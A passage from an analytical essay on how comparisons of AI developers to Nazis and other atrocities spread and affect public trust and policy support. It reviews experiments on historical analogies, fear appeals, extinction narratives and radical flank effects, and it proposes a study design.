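Seeing that a post is popular can also make people angrier. PsyPost describes research by Curtis Puryear and colleagues, who found that widely shared tweets about climate change, immigration and COVID-19 often drew more angry replies. Their follow-up experiments with nearly 1,500 people supported the idea that posts about a threat provoke more outrage as they go viral.

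Chinese technologists' overwhelming support for Liu might have been a cascade within one community, but they might also have disliked Anthropic already. On LessWrong, social pressure mostly worked against the comparison with Eichmann. Several members criticised it, and it didn't catch on.

### Who gains from alarming comparisons

Campaigners get attention from alarming language, as Gibbs did, and publishers get readers. AI companies may gain importance, if Serazio is right that a product capable of ending the world sounds powerful.

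Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024), in *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, make the fullest case against publishers. They use "technopanic" for an intense reaction by the public, politicians and academics to a new technology. They write that coverage in 2022 dealt mainly with copyright and cheating students, but changed after a *New York Times* columnist's account of an unsettling conversation with Microsoft's chatbot became one of the newspaper's most-read stories. By June 2023, *Time* had put "THE END OF HUMANITY" on its cover. They quote two analysts who say that once the media notice a panic, each outlet tries to outdo the last.

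Weiss-Blatt is a communications researcher. Adam Thierer works at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, and Taylor Barkley directs public policy at the Abundance Institute, which promotes new technologies. Both organisations tend to oppose strict regulation, so it suits them to attribute demand for regulation to panic. That is a reason to check their evidence, which consists of selected examples of extreme rhetoric. One example, from the physicist Max Tegmark, hardly fits the charge of inventing a monster, because he writes that if superintelligence drives us extinct, "it probably won't be because it turned evil or conscious".

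A bigger problem with the list of warning signs is that it includes calls for sweeping regulation as a sign of panic. Religious language and allusions to *The Terminator* are reasonable things to be suspicious of. But someone who examined the evidence calmly and concluded that governments should ban superintelligence would also look panicked by this test.

In *Talking existential risk into being*, Westerstrand, Westerstrand and Koskinen (2024) focus more on how the claim gains authority. They argue that people who control who gets to speak about a technology also influence how others develop and regulate it. Their best example comes from Britain, where the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of companies including OpenAI and Google DeepMind in 2023, then warned of extinction in language that journalists recognised as the companies' own. His deputy repeated the message at the United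 Nations. Before Sunak's AI summit that autumn, 122 organisations protested in an open letter that industry voices were dominating the discussion.

Westerstrand and colleagues judge the extinction argument by three standards from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. An honest contribution to a debate should be true, sincere, and consistent with the norms of the setting. They think the extinction argument has problems on all three. On truth, they argue that it's a conceptual mistake to treat intelligence as something a brain's material produces and engineers could therefore copy. This is their weakest point, because a machine that could find a way to kill everyone would be just as dangerous whether or not it counted as intelligent.

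Habermas's standards are more useful for judging atrocity comparisons. Newport's "digital holocaust" doesn't meet the standard of sincerity, because he doesn't expect one. The commenter who called AI "the new Hitler" was sincere, but that doesn't make the comparison true.

In a moral panic, according to a winter 2025 essay in New Humanist, influential people create "folk devils", a sociologists' term for those the public comes to see as embodying a threat. The essay suggests that either superintelligence or the companies building it could become folk devils. Frightened legislators may then pass laws that outlast the panic. But opponents of regulation use fear too. According to the essay, the investor Peter Thiel derided a proposal to monitor the computing power used for AI as a blueprint for totalitarianism. The essay also accepts that governments might do too little about a plausible danger,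 partly because companies lobby against regulation.

### When a contagious fear is justified

These explanations are about why people repeat a claim, so none of them can show that it is false. Kuran and Sunstein say that campaigns of this kind often do good by forcing debate on problems people have ignored, and their examples of cascades include the struggle for black civil rights.

In 1999 Kuran and Sunstein wrote that nobody had proved the contamination at Love Canal ever posed a significant risk. The case has looked less clear since 2011, when researchers from New York's health department reported more premature births than expected among women who had lived beside the canal. The study couldn't establish that the chemicals were responsible, but some of the worry may have been right even though much of the evidence people cited for it was wrong.

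Kuran and Sunstein note that people with a lot of information of their own may remain unmoved by a cascade. One way to judge a contagious fear is therefore to ask such people, including alignment researchers and informed sceptics such as Gary Marcus, why they believe what they do, rather than count how many people agree with them. This method is imperfect because a cascade can also happen within a small group of specialists who read one another's posts and care about one another's approval.

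### How common the comparisons are

None of these studies counted comparisons of AI to Nazis, genocide or terrorism, so it is unclear how common they are. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues picked striking examples, and Kuzmina's 21 tweets and articles were about other subjects. A reliable count would need a random sample of posts or news stories about AI and a rule for what qualifies. It would also have to separate people who make a comparison from those who only report or condemn one. Otherwise, a single remark like Liu's could be counted hundreds of times.

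The main news reports on Coxon contained no atrocity comparisons, which suggests that they may be rare in ordinary journalism, though that was one story in one month. Comparisons to Hitler and Eichmann are easy to remember, so they would probably seem common even if only one post in 10,000 contained one.

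## What experiments show about trust and support for policy

Atrocity comparisons affect policy only if they change what people think or do. They might make people pay more attention to a warning about AI, believe it more, trust the speaker more or less, or support a particular policy. These effects don't always occur together. For instance, a survey with questions only about the danger from AI would have missed Barak's reaction to the Eichmann comparison.

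Most of the relevant experiments are about wars, climate change or protest, so the weight they deserve depends partly on how closely they resemble a comparison between AI and an atrocity.

### Historical comparisons in foreign crises

The psychologist Thomas Gilovich tested whether a trivial reminder of history can change a policy recommendation. In *Seeing the past in the present* (1981), he asked 42 political science students what the United States should do about an imaginary crisis in which an aggressive country threatened a small neighbour. Some students read a version with hints of the Second World War, such as refugees fleeing in boxcars and a briefing in Winston Churchill Hall. Others read a version with hints of Vietnam, such as refugees in small boats and a briefing in Dean Rusk Hall, named after a secretary of state from the Vietnam years.

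None of these details is relevant to whether to intervene, but students who read the Second World War version favoured stronger action. They didn't rate the crisis as more similar to that war than the other students did, so they were probably unaware of the influence. Gilovich found a similar effect among 14 sportswriters and 18 football coaches, who rated imaginary players more highly when the description included an irrelevant comparison with a professional in the same position.

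The samples were tiny, and the students were given hints of a comparison rather than an explicit one. Still, the experiment measured support for a policy, which many later experiments did not.

Ten years later, an open comparison with Hitler helped take the United States to war. After Saddam Hussein invaded Kuwait, President George H. W. Bush and his supporters likened him to Hitler, while opponents of the war warned of another Vietnam. Spellman and Holyoak (1992), in *If Saddam Is Hitler Then Who Is George Bush?*, studied how people complete such a comparison. In the two days after the war began, they asked 122 students in Los Angeles to assume that Saddam was Hitler and match the other people and countries in the Gulf to those of the Second World War.

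Only 42 of them gave answers that the researchers could use for the main analysis. Most of the rest either could not say who Bush was or left out some other part. Among the 42, the answers formed two coherent sets:

| | America in 1991 is wartime America | America in 1991 is wartime Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Bush is Roosevelt | 21 | 2 |
| Bush is Churchill | 6 | 13 |

Students who matched Bush to Roosevelt nearly always matched his country to Roosevelt's, and most of those who matched him to Churchill matched it to Churchill's. In a second experiment, 76 students first read one of four short histories of the war, all accurate but different in emphasis. Among students whose history stressed Roosevelt and America, 11 chose that pair and one chose Churchill and Britain. Among those whose history stressed Churchill and Britain, two chose Roosevelt and America and 11 chose Churchill and Britain.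 So a speaker can change the roles people assign without telling them anything false.

Spellman and Holyoak found that people who accept one match tend to supply the others. They didn't test whether the comparison made anyone support the war. If Anthropic is Hitler's Germany, as in Liu Shengyu's remark, his readers could easily cast DeepSeek as the Allies. A listener who accepts a comparison of developers to bin Laden could likewise look for someone to match the soldiers who shot him.

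Much larger experiments have since measured support for policy. In *Learning From Yesterday, Today*, Blair, Lendway and Schwartz (2024) presented 4,444 Americans with imaginary crises set in 2030. In one, China invades Taiwan and the president proposes a strong military response. Some participants read that he justified it by citing the Munich Agreement of 1938, in which Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia. Others read no justification. Other scenarios used the Cuban Missile Crisis and the wars in Bosnia, Vietnam and the Philippines.

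Averaged over all the scenarios, a historical comparison raised the share of people who thought the president had chosen the best strategy by 7.4 percentage points. It had a larger effect on opinions of the president himself, raising the share who gave him good ratings for competence, intelligence and knowledge of history by 14.2 points.

These results favour people who make comparisons, but the comparisons with Vietnam and the Philippines had no clear effect. The president used them to argue against overthrowing Iran's government, when his plan was a limited strike on its nuclear sites. Blair and colleagues suggest that a comparison has to support the chosen policy directly, not merely discredit another one. Someone who likens superintelligence to Nazi Germany may have the same trouble, because the comparison gives no reason to prefer a treaty to a licensing law or a limit on chips.

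The third experiment also included a president who cited the advice of experts and one who relied on his gut. The comparison with Munich worked better than relying on gut feeling but no better than citing experts. Part of its success in the other experiments may therefore have come from giving people any reason at all.

### The word "genocide" and the Holocaust

The experiment closest to an atrocity comparison produced a much weaker result. *Naming crimes*, the researchers' account on OpenGlobalRights, describes how 300 Americans read one of two versions of an invented news story about the Democratic Republic of Congo. In the story, the government had killed an estimated 20,000 civilians in three months, and the Red Cross feared hundreds of thousands more deaths. A State Department spokesman and the UN secretary-general deplored the killing of civilians in both versions, but called it genocide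 in only one.

The label raised the share of people who said the killing was "definitely" genocide from 26 to 41 per cent. But it had little effect on whether they wanted the United States to intervene or thought the killers were evil. Those differences never exceeded 0.3 points on a six-point scale, and none was statistically significant.

The full study had another version that explicitly compared the killing to the Holocaust. That version made even less difference, 0.14 points on average compared with 0.23 for the word "genocide". Kuzmina, who thinks Holocaust analogies often end reasonable argument, cites this research as a sign that such analogies may not sway the public much.

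The study was large enough to detect a difference of half a point almost every time, but it could easily have missed a smaller one. The label also had little to add to a story about 20,000 dead civilians, since 77 per cent of those who had not read the word "genocide" already thought the killing probably or definitely was genocide.

That may explain why Blair and colleagues found an effect here and the Congo researchers did not. In the Taiwan scenario, people who didn't read the comparison got no justification for the policy, while everyone in the Congo study read about the massacres. If so, a comparison helps most when the audience has no other reason to agree. A warning that AI could kill everyone already gives people a reason, much as the Congo story did, so adding a Nazi comparison may gain the speaker very little.

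There is also a little evidence about Hitler comparisons in domestic politics. A blog post, *Does invoking Hitler work as a rhetorical strategy?* (2018), quotes the political scientist Justin Murphy on his experiment with comparisons between Donald Trump and Hitler. Murphy concluded cautiously that likening a policy to one of Hitler's may not reduce support for it. But he hadn't recorded participants' politics, and he thought the comparison might drive Republicans and Democrats in opposite directions. If so, the two reactions would cancel out, and the average would show little effect even if the comparison divided people sharply.

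### What accusations do to the accuser

In the study by Blair and colleagues, a president gained stature by comparing a foreign government to Hitler's. Critics who compare AI researchers to Eichmann are accusing people in their own country, some of whom hear the accusation. Research on political insults is closer to that situation, and its results are less favorable to the accuser.

Researchers at IUPUI, a university in Indianapolis, gave 2,016 Americans invented news stories in which one politician did or didn't call another "crooked" or "heartless". The insult had no detectable effect on how people rated its target, but it could harm the politician who used it. A Democrat who used it lost support among both Democrats and Republicans.

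*Winning votes and changing minds* (Kollberg 2025) reports a larger experiment with about 9,000 people in Britain. Imaginary candidates argued for various policies either in ordinary terms or in populist ones, which set a good people against an evil elite. On average, the populist arguments lowered voters' opinion of the candidate. This is relevant to Geoffrey Miller's plan to call the builders of AI evil, since he expected moral condemnation to make critics more believable. But voters may allow a worried parent or a former employee stronger language than they allow a politician.

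Neither experiment used an insult as severe as "Nazi". A harsher accusation might do more damage to the accuser, or it might convince people that only something very serious could have provoked it. The insult studies don't rule out the second possibility, which is Miller's idea.

The Effective Altruism Forum writer skluug thinks that avoiding a frightening comparison can also make people trust a speaker less. When researchers insist that the danger from AI is nothing like *The Terminator* and then describe machines that kill everyone, skluug objects, listeners may wonder whether they have misunderstood or whether the speaker is hiding something. The resemblance is real, since the machines in the first film attack because they see people as a threat. skluug's claim is an argument rather than an experimental finding, but it would be easy to test.

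### Dire messages about the climate

An atrocity comparison also makes a warning gloomier, and campaigners have long worried that gloom backfires. They often cite a 2011 paper by Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer. In the first of its two experiments, 97 students in California read an article about global warming that ended with either terrible consequences or possible solutions. Students who strongly believed that the world is just became more sceptical about global warming after reading the dire ending.

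Feinberg and Willer argue that a catastrophe that strikes innocent people contradicts the belief that people get what they deserve, and that some readers protect this belief by doubting the catastrophe. In the second experiment, 45 people unscrambled sentences that suggested the world is just or unjust, then watched alarming videos about global warming. Those who had read that the world is just were more sceptical afterwards and less willing to reduce their own emissions.

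The idea would apply strongly to extinction from AI, which would kill children as well as the engineers who built it. But the two experiments had only 142 participants in total, which is very few for a claim that people have repeated for 15 years. In the first experiment, the article that left out the horrors also added solutions, so readers may have responded to the solutions instead.

Research on frightening messages in general has had different results. In 2015, Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined the results of 127 papers, most of them about health, with more than 27,000 participants in total. On average, frightening messages moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the recommended direction. The effect was larger when the message also included steps people could take against the danger. The researchers found no circumstances in which fear backfired.

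It is easy to advise people on what to do about smoking and much harder to advise them about superintelligence. A comparison with the Nazis may even make this harder, since it implies a duty to resist but includes no guidance on how an ordinary person should do so.

The largest test of gloomy messages is a 2024 study by Madalina Vlasceanu and many colleagues. They tried 11 ways of encouraging action on climate change with 59,440 people in 63 countries. One was a set of grim facts in a "doom and gloom" style. Afterwards, participants said how far they believed in climate change, how much they supported policies against it, and whether they would share information about it online. They could also work through tedious pages of numbers, and each page they finished paid for a real tree.

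| Outcome | Method that raised it most | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in climate change | Making the problem feel closer to home | 2.3 per cent |
| Support for policies | Writing a letter to someone in a future generation | 2.6 per cent |
| Willingness to share information | Gloomy facts | 12.1 per cent |
| Effort on the tree-planting task | None | None |

The gloomy message increased sharing more than any of the other 10 methods, but it did not come first on any other measure. None of the 11 methods got people to plant more trees, and several led them to plant fewer. The increase in sharing fits the evidence that moral and emotional words help posts spread. A campaigner who judged the message only by its shares would have been wrong about its effects on belief, support for policy and effort.

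The result also counts against Feinberg and Willer's conclusion as a general rule, since a message that reliably made people doubt climate change would be unlikely to make them share information about it. Gloomy messages may still increase doubt among a minority who believe strongly in a just world.

### Whether extinction crowds out present harm

Critics often say that extinction warnings distract people from the damage AI is doing now. The Intercept, an American news site, made this claim in September 2026. Sofia Liguori made a similar complaint about the attention given to rogue models.

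Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. In three experiments, participants read news headlines that presented AI as a threat to humanity's survival, as a source of present problems such as bias and misinformation, or as a benefit to society. They then said how worried they were about various risks.

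Headlines about extinction made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. Participants cared more about these present harms than about extinction, whatever they had read. In the University of Zurich's announcement, Gilardi concludes that public debate shouldn't be "either-or".

The researchers don't seem to have designed the study to help people who warn of extinction. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a LessWrong essay that welcomes the result, complains that Hoes announced it with a dismissive reference to "sci-fi doom".

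The experiment is strong evidence against one form of the distraction claim, that worrying about extinction makes people worry less about anything else. Liguori's complaint is closer to another form, that discussing extinction leaves less time and space for other issues. A Senate hearing lasts a few hours, a newspaper has one front page, and a company's executives can choose which questions to answer. A legislator could worry equally about extinction and Gaza and still have time to write only one bill. A survey about headlines doesn't measure how legislators spend their time. To test the second form, someone would have to count hearings, articles and bills before and after a prominent warning such as Coxon's.

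California's SB 53 deals with catastrophes, and its supporters could have put the same effort into addressing surveillance or weapons contracts. But rules that make companies report serious incidents can also reveal present harms. So attention to one danger might leave a legislature less time for the other, or it might build institutions that help with it.

### What makes people willing to act

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked what would get people to sign a petition or contact their representative. They wrote 18 messages about AI, three on each of six themes, and showed them to 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Each participant answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time, and so saw each message about three times on average.

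Of the six themes, messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and messages about extinction did worst. Extinction ranked last or second to last in most groups, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth. Messages about weapons of mass destruction, the theme closest to Aum Shinrikyo, did moderately well and appealed most to Trump voters and the oldest participants.

Two of the researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns to engage the public on the risks of AI. The others come from Blue State, a campaign agency, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. The researchers say they want to mobilise people. They also take extinction seriously, so they had no obvious reason to want it to come last.

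Trippenbach and colleagues give three psychological reasons for its failure. People avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage poorly with dangers that have no connection to their own lives. All three reasons are plausible, but the researchers acknowledge that nobody had tested them directly on messages about AI. The ranking shows which messages did worse, but not why.

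A ranking also doesn't show that extinction messages fail outright. The method forces people to choose, so some message has to rank last even if all 18 would move them. With only three messages per theme, one clumsy sentence can also lower a theme's score. Much of the low score for mental health came from a line about an AI therapist who made someone doubt reality.

Part of the paper's argument is now outdated. It cites low numbers of internet searches for "AI extinction" as evidence that the theme struggles to hold attention, but ten months later Coxon's warning drew an enormous audience. This doesn't contradict the ranking, since reading a post is far easier than writing to a member of Congress.

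The best argument for atrocity comparisons in any of this research is in one of the paper's footnotes, although the authors do not use it that way. They ask why *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, influenced the public when nuclear war was also an abstract threat to everyone. They answer that people had seen pictures of Hiroshima and that many could remember bombed cities from the Second World War. A historical comparison might similarly make the threat from AI feel less abstract. But Hiroshima was bombed with the kind of weapon shown in the film, while the Holocaust has no such connection with AI.

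Trippenbach and colleagues recommend starting with worries about jobs and children, then connecting them to laws that would also reduce catastrophic risks, such as independent audits and testing before release. This might win support for a policy, but it could lose trust. Nate Soares gave the same warning about timid proposals. A voter who backed audits to protect teenagers might feel misled on learning that the campaign's main concern was extinction. The survey had no question about trust, so it doesn't show how much would be lost.

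Other researchers have studied the comparisons people already make. In 2025 Myra Cheng and colleagues published an analysis of more than 12,000 metaphors for AI, collected from Americans over a year. The metaphors people chose helped predict how much they trusted AI and whether they wanted to use it. But people who already distrust AI will tend to choose negative metaphors, so this doesn't show that hearing one would change anybody's mind. The study also measured trust in AI rather than trust in its critics.

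### Extreme allies

If one critic calls AI researchers Nazis, the public may think differently about another critic who only wants audits. Sociologists call this a *radical flank effect*, the change that a movement's most extreme members cause in support for its moderates. The extremists may increase that support by making moderates look reasonable, or reduce it by making the whole movement look unhinged.

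Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff published six experiments in 2020 in which Americans learned about movements that used either mild tactics or extreme ones, such as blocking highways or vandalising property. The causes included animal rights, opposition to abortion and opposition to Trump. People supported a movement less when it used extreme tactics, largely because they no longer identified with its members. In five of the six experiments, they also became less favourable to the cause itself.

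Two years later Brent Simpson, Willer and Feinberg reported two experiments with 2,772 people, one about animal rights and the other about climate change. This time participants read about two groups within the same movement. When one group used radical tactics, people supported the moderate group more. They saw the moderate group as less extreme when the other group was radical, even though its description stayed the same.

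These findings are compatible because the experiments measured support for different groups. The 2020 experiments measured support for the people who used extreme tactics and for their cause. The 2022 experiments measured support for another group that participants could clearly tell apart from the radicals. A group that uses extreme tactics can therefore lose support while increasing support for another group.

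Suppose people would rate a moderate group 50 out of 100 if they had heard of no other group, and would rate an extreme group 20. People who think the two are one movement will rate it between 20 and 50, so the moderates' rating falls. People who see two separate organisations may compare them and raise the moderates' rating to 55. Whether the extreme group helps or hurts the moderates then depends on whether the public can tell the groups apart.

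Something like the second reaction seems to have happened in Britain in November 2022, when the climate group Just Stop Oil disrupted the motorway around London. Markus Ostarek and colleagues surveyed about 1,400 people just before and after the protests. Support for Friends of the Earth, a long-established and much milder organisation, rose from 50.3 to 52.9 per cent. People who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil were more likely to move towards Friends of the Earth. The increase of 2.6 points is small, and other news that month could have contributed to it.

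The 2020 experiments support Barak's doubts about Miller's campaign of shaming. But Barak had compared the campaign to an animal rights group, and in one of the 2022 experiments, which was about animal rights, the radicals helped the moderates. So Miller might lose respect while making Soares look measured, if people knew the two men disagreed.

It's doubtful that harsh words alone would have even this effect. In the 2022 experiments, radical tactics such as property destruction produced it, but a radical agenda did not. Calling someone Eichmann is neither a tactic of that kind nor an agenda, so it's unclear which result applies.

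The firebomb attack on Sam Altman's home is closer to what the researchers tested. PauseAI's condemnation of violence should have helped people distinguish its members from the suspect. But commentators who said that belief in extinction from AI leads logically to violence encouraged people to see everyone who fears AI as one movement. The experiments suggest that whether people group moderates with the attacker may affect support for the moderates more than the attack itself does. None of the experiments measured whether moderates gained support for a particular law.

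### The missing experiment

No experiment described here tested a warning about AI with and without an atrocity comparison and measured all four outcomes. Hatz's review of the nuclear analogy is the most thorough scholarly work on any comparison in this debate, but it covers how researchers use the analogy, not how the public reacts to it.

The experiment would be fairly simple to run. Participants would read a short statement by an AI researcher, with a version chosen at random:

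| Version | What it would contain |
|---|---|
| Unrelated | A statement about AI that mentions no danger |
| Plain warning | A one-in-ten chance that AI kills everyone within a decade |
| Mild comparison | The same warning, plus an aircraft maker that expects a disaster and keeps flying |
| Atrocity without blame | The same warning, plus the Aztecs and the Spanish ships |
| Atrocity with blame | The same warning, plus a comparison of AI developers to Eichmann |

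The important contrast is between the plain warning and the versions below it, because only that would separate the effect of the comparison from the effect of hearing that AI might kill everyone. The aircraft version would show whether any vivid comparison works as well as a comparison to an atrocity. The last two versions would separate the effect of the source's horror from the effect of the accusation.

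Each outcome needs its own measure. For attention, researchers could record how long people read the statement and whether they share it. For belief, they could ask people how likely they think extinction is. For trust, they would need to ask about both the speaker's honesty and competence, because Blair and colleagues asked only about competence. For policy, participants could choose between specific laws and then decide whether to send a message to their representative, which takes some effort. Asking again a month later would show whether any effects lasted.

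Small effects require many people. Suppose about half of the participants support a law, and researchers want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of *d* between two versions at the usual standard of significance. The number they need in each group is roughly

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.5 × 0.5 / *d*²

Detecting a difference of five percentage points would take 1,568 people per group, or 7,840 for all five versions. Hoes and Gilardi had more than that. If the true difference is two points, about the size of the best results for belief and policy in the climate study, each group would need 9,800 people.

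Results for the public would not settle how such comparisons affect people inside AI companies, where Barak's reaction was strongest. These companies employ far fewer people, and researchers would struggle to recruit many of them. By the same formula, a survey with 200 employees per group could detect a difference of 14 points or more. It would miss a slight change in how staff regard their critics, but would probably detect a change as large as Barak's if many of his colleagues shared it.
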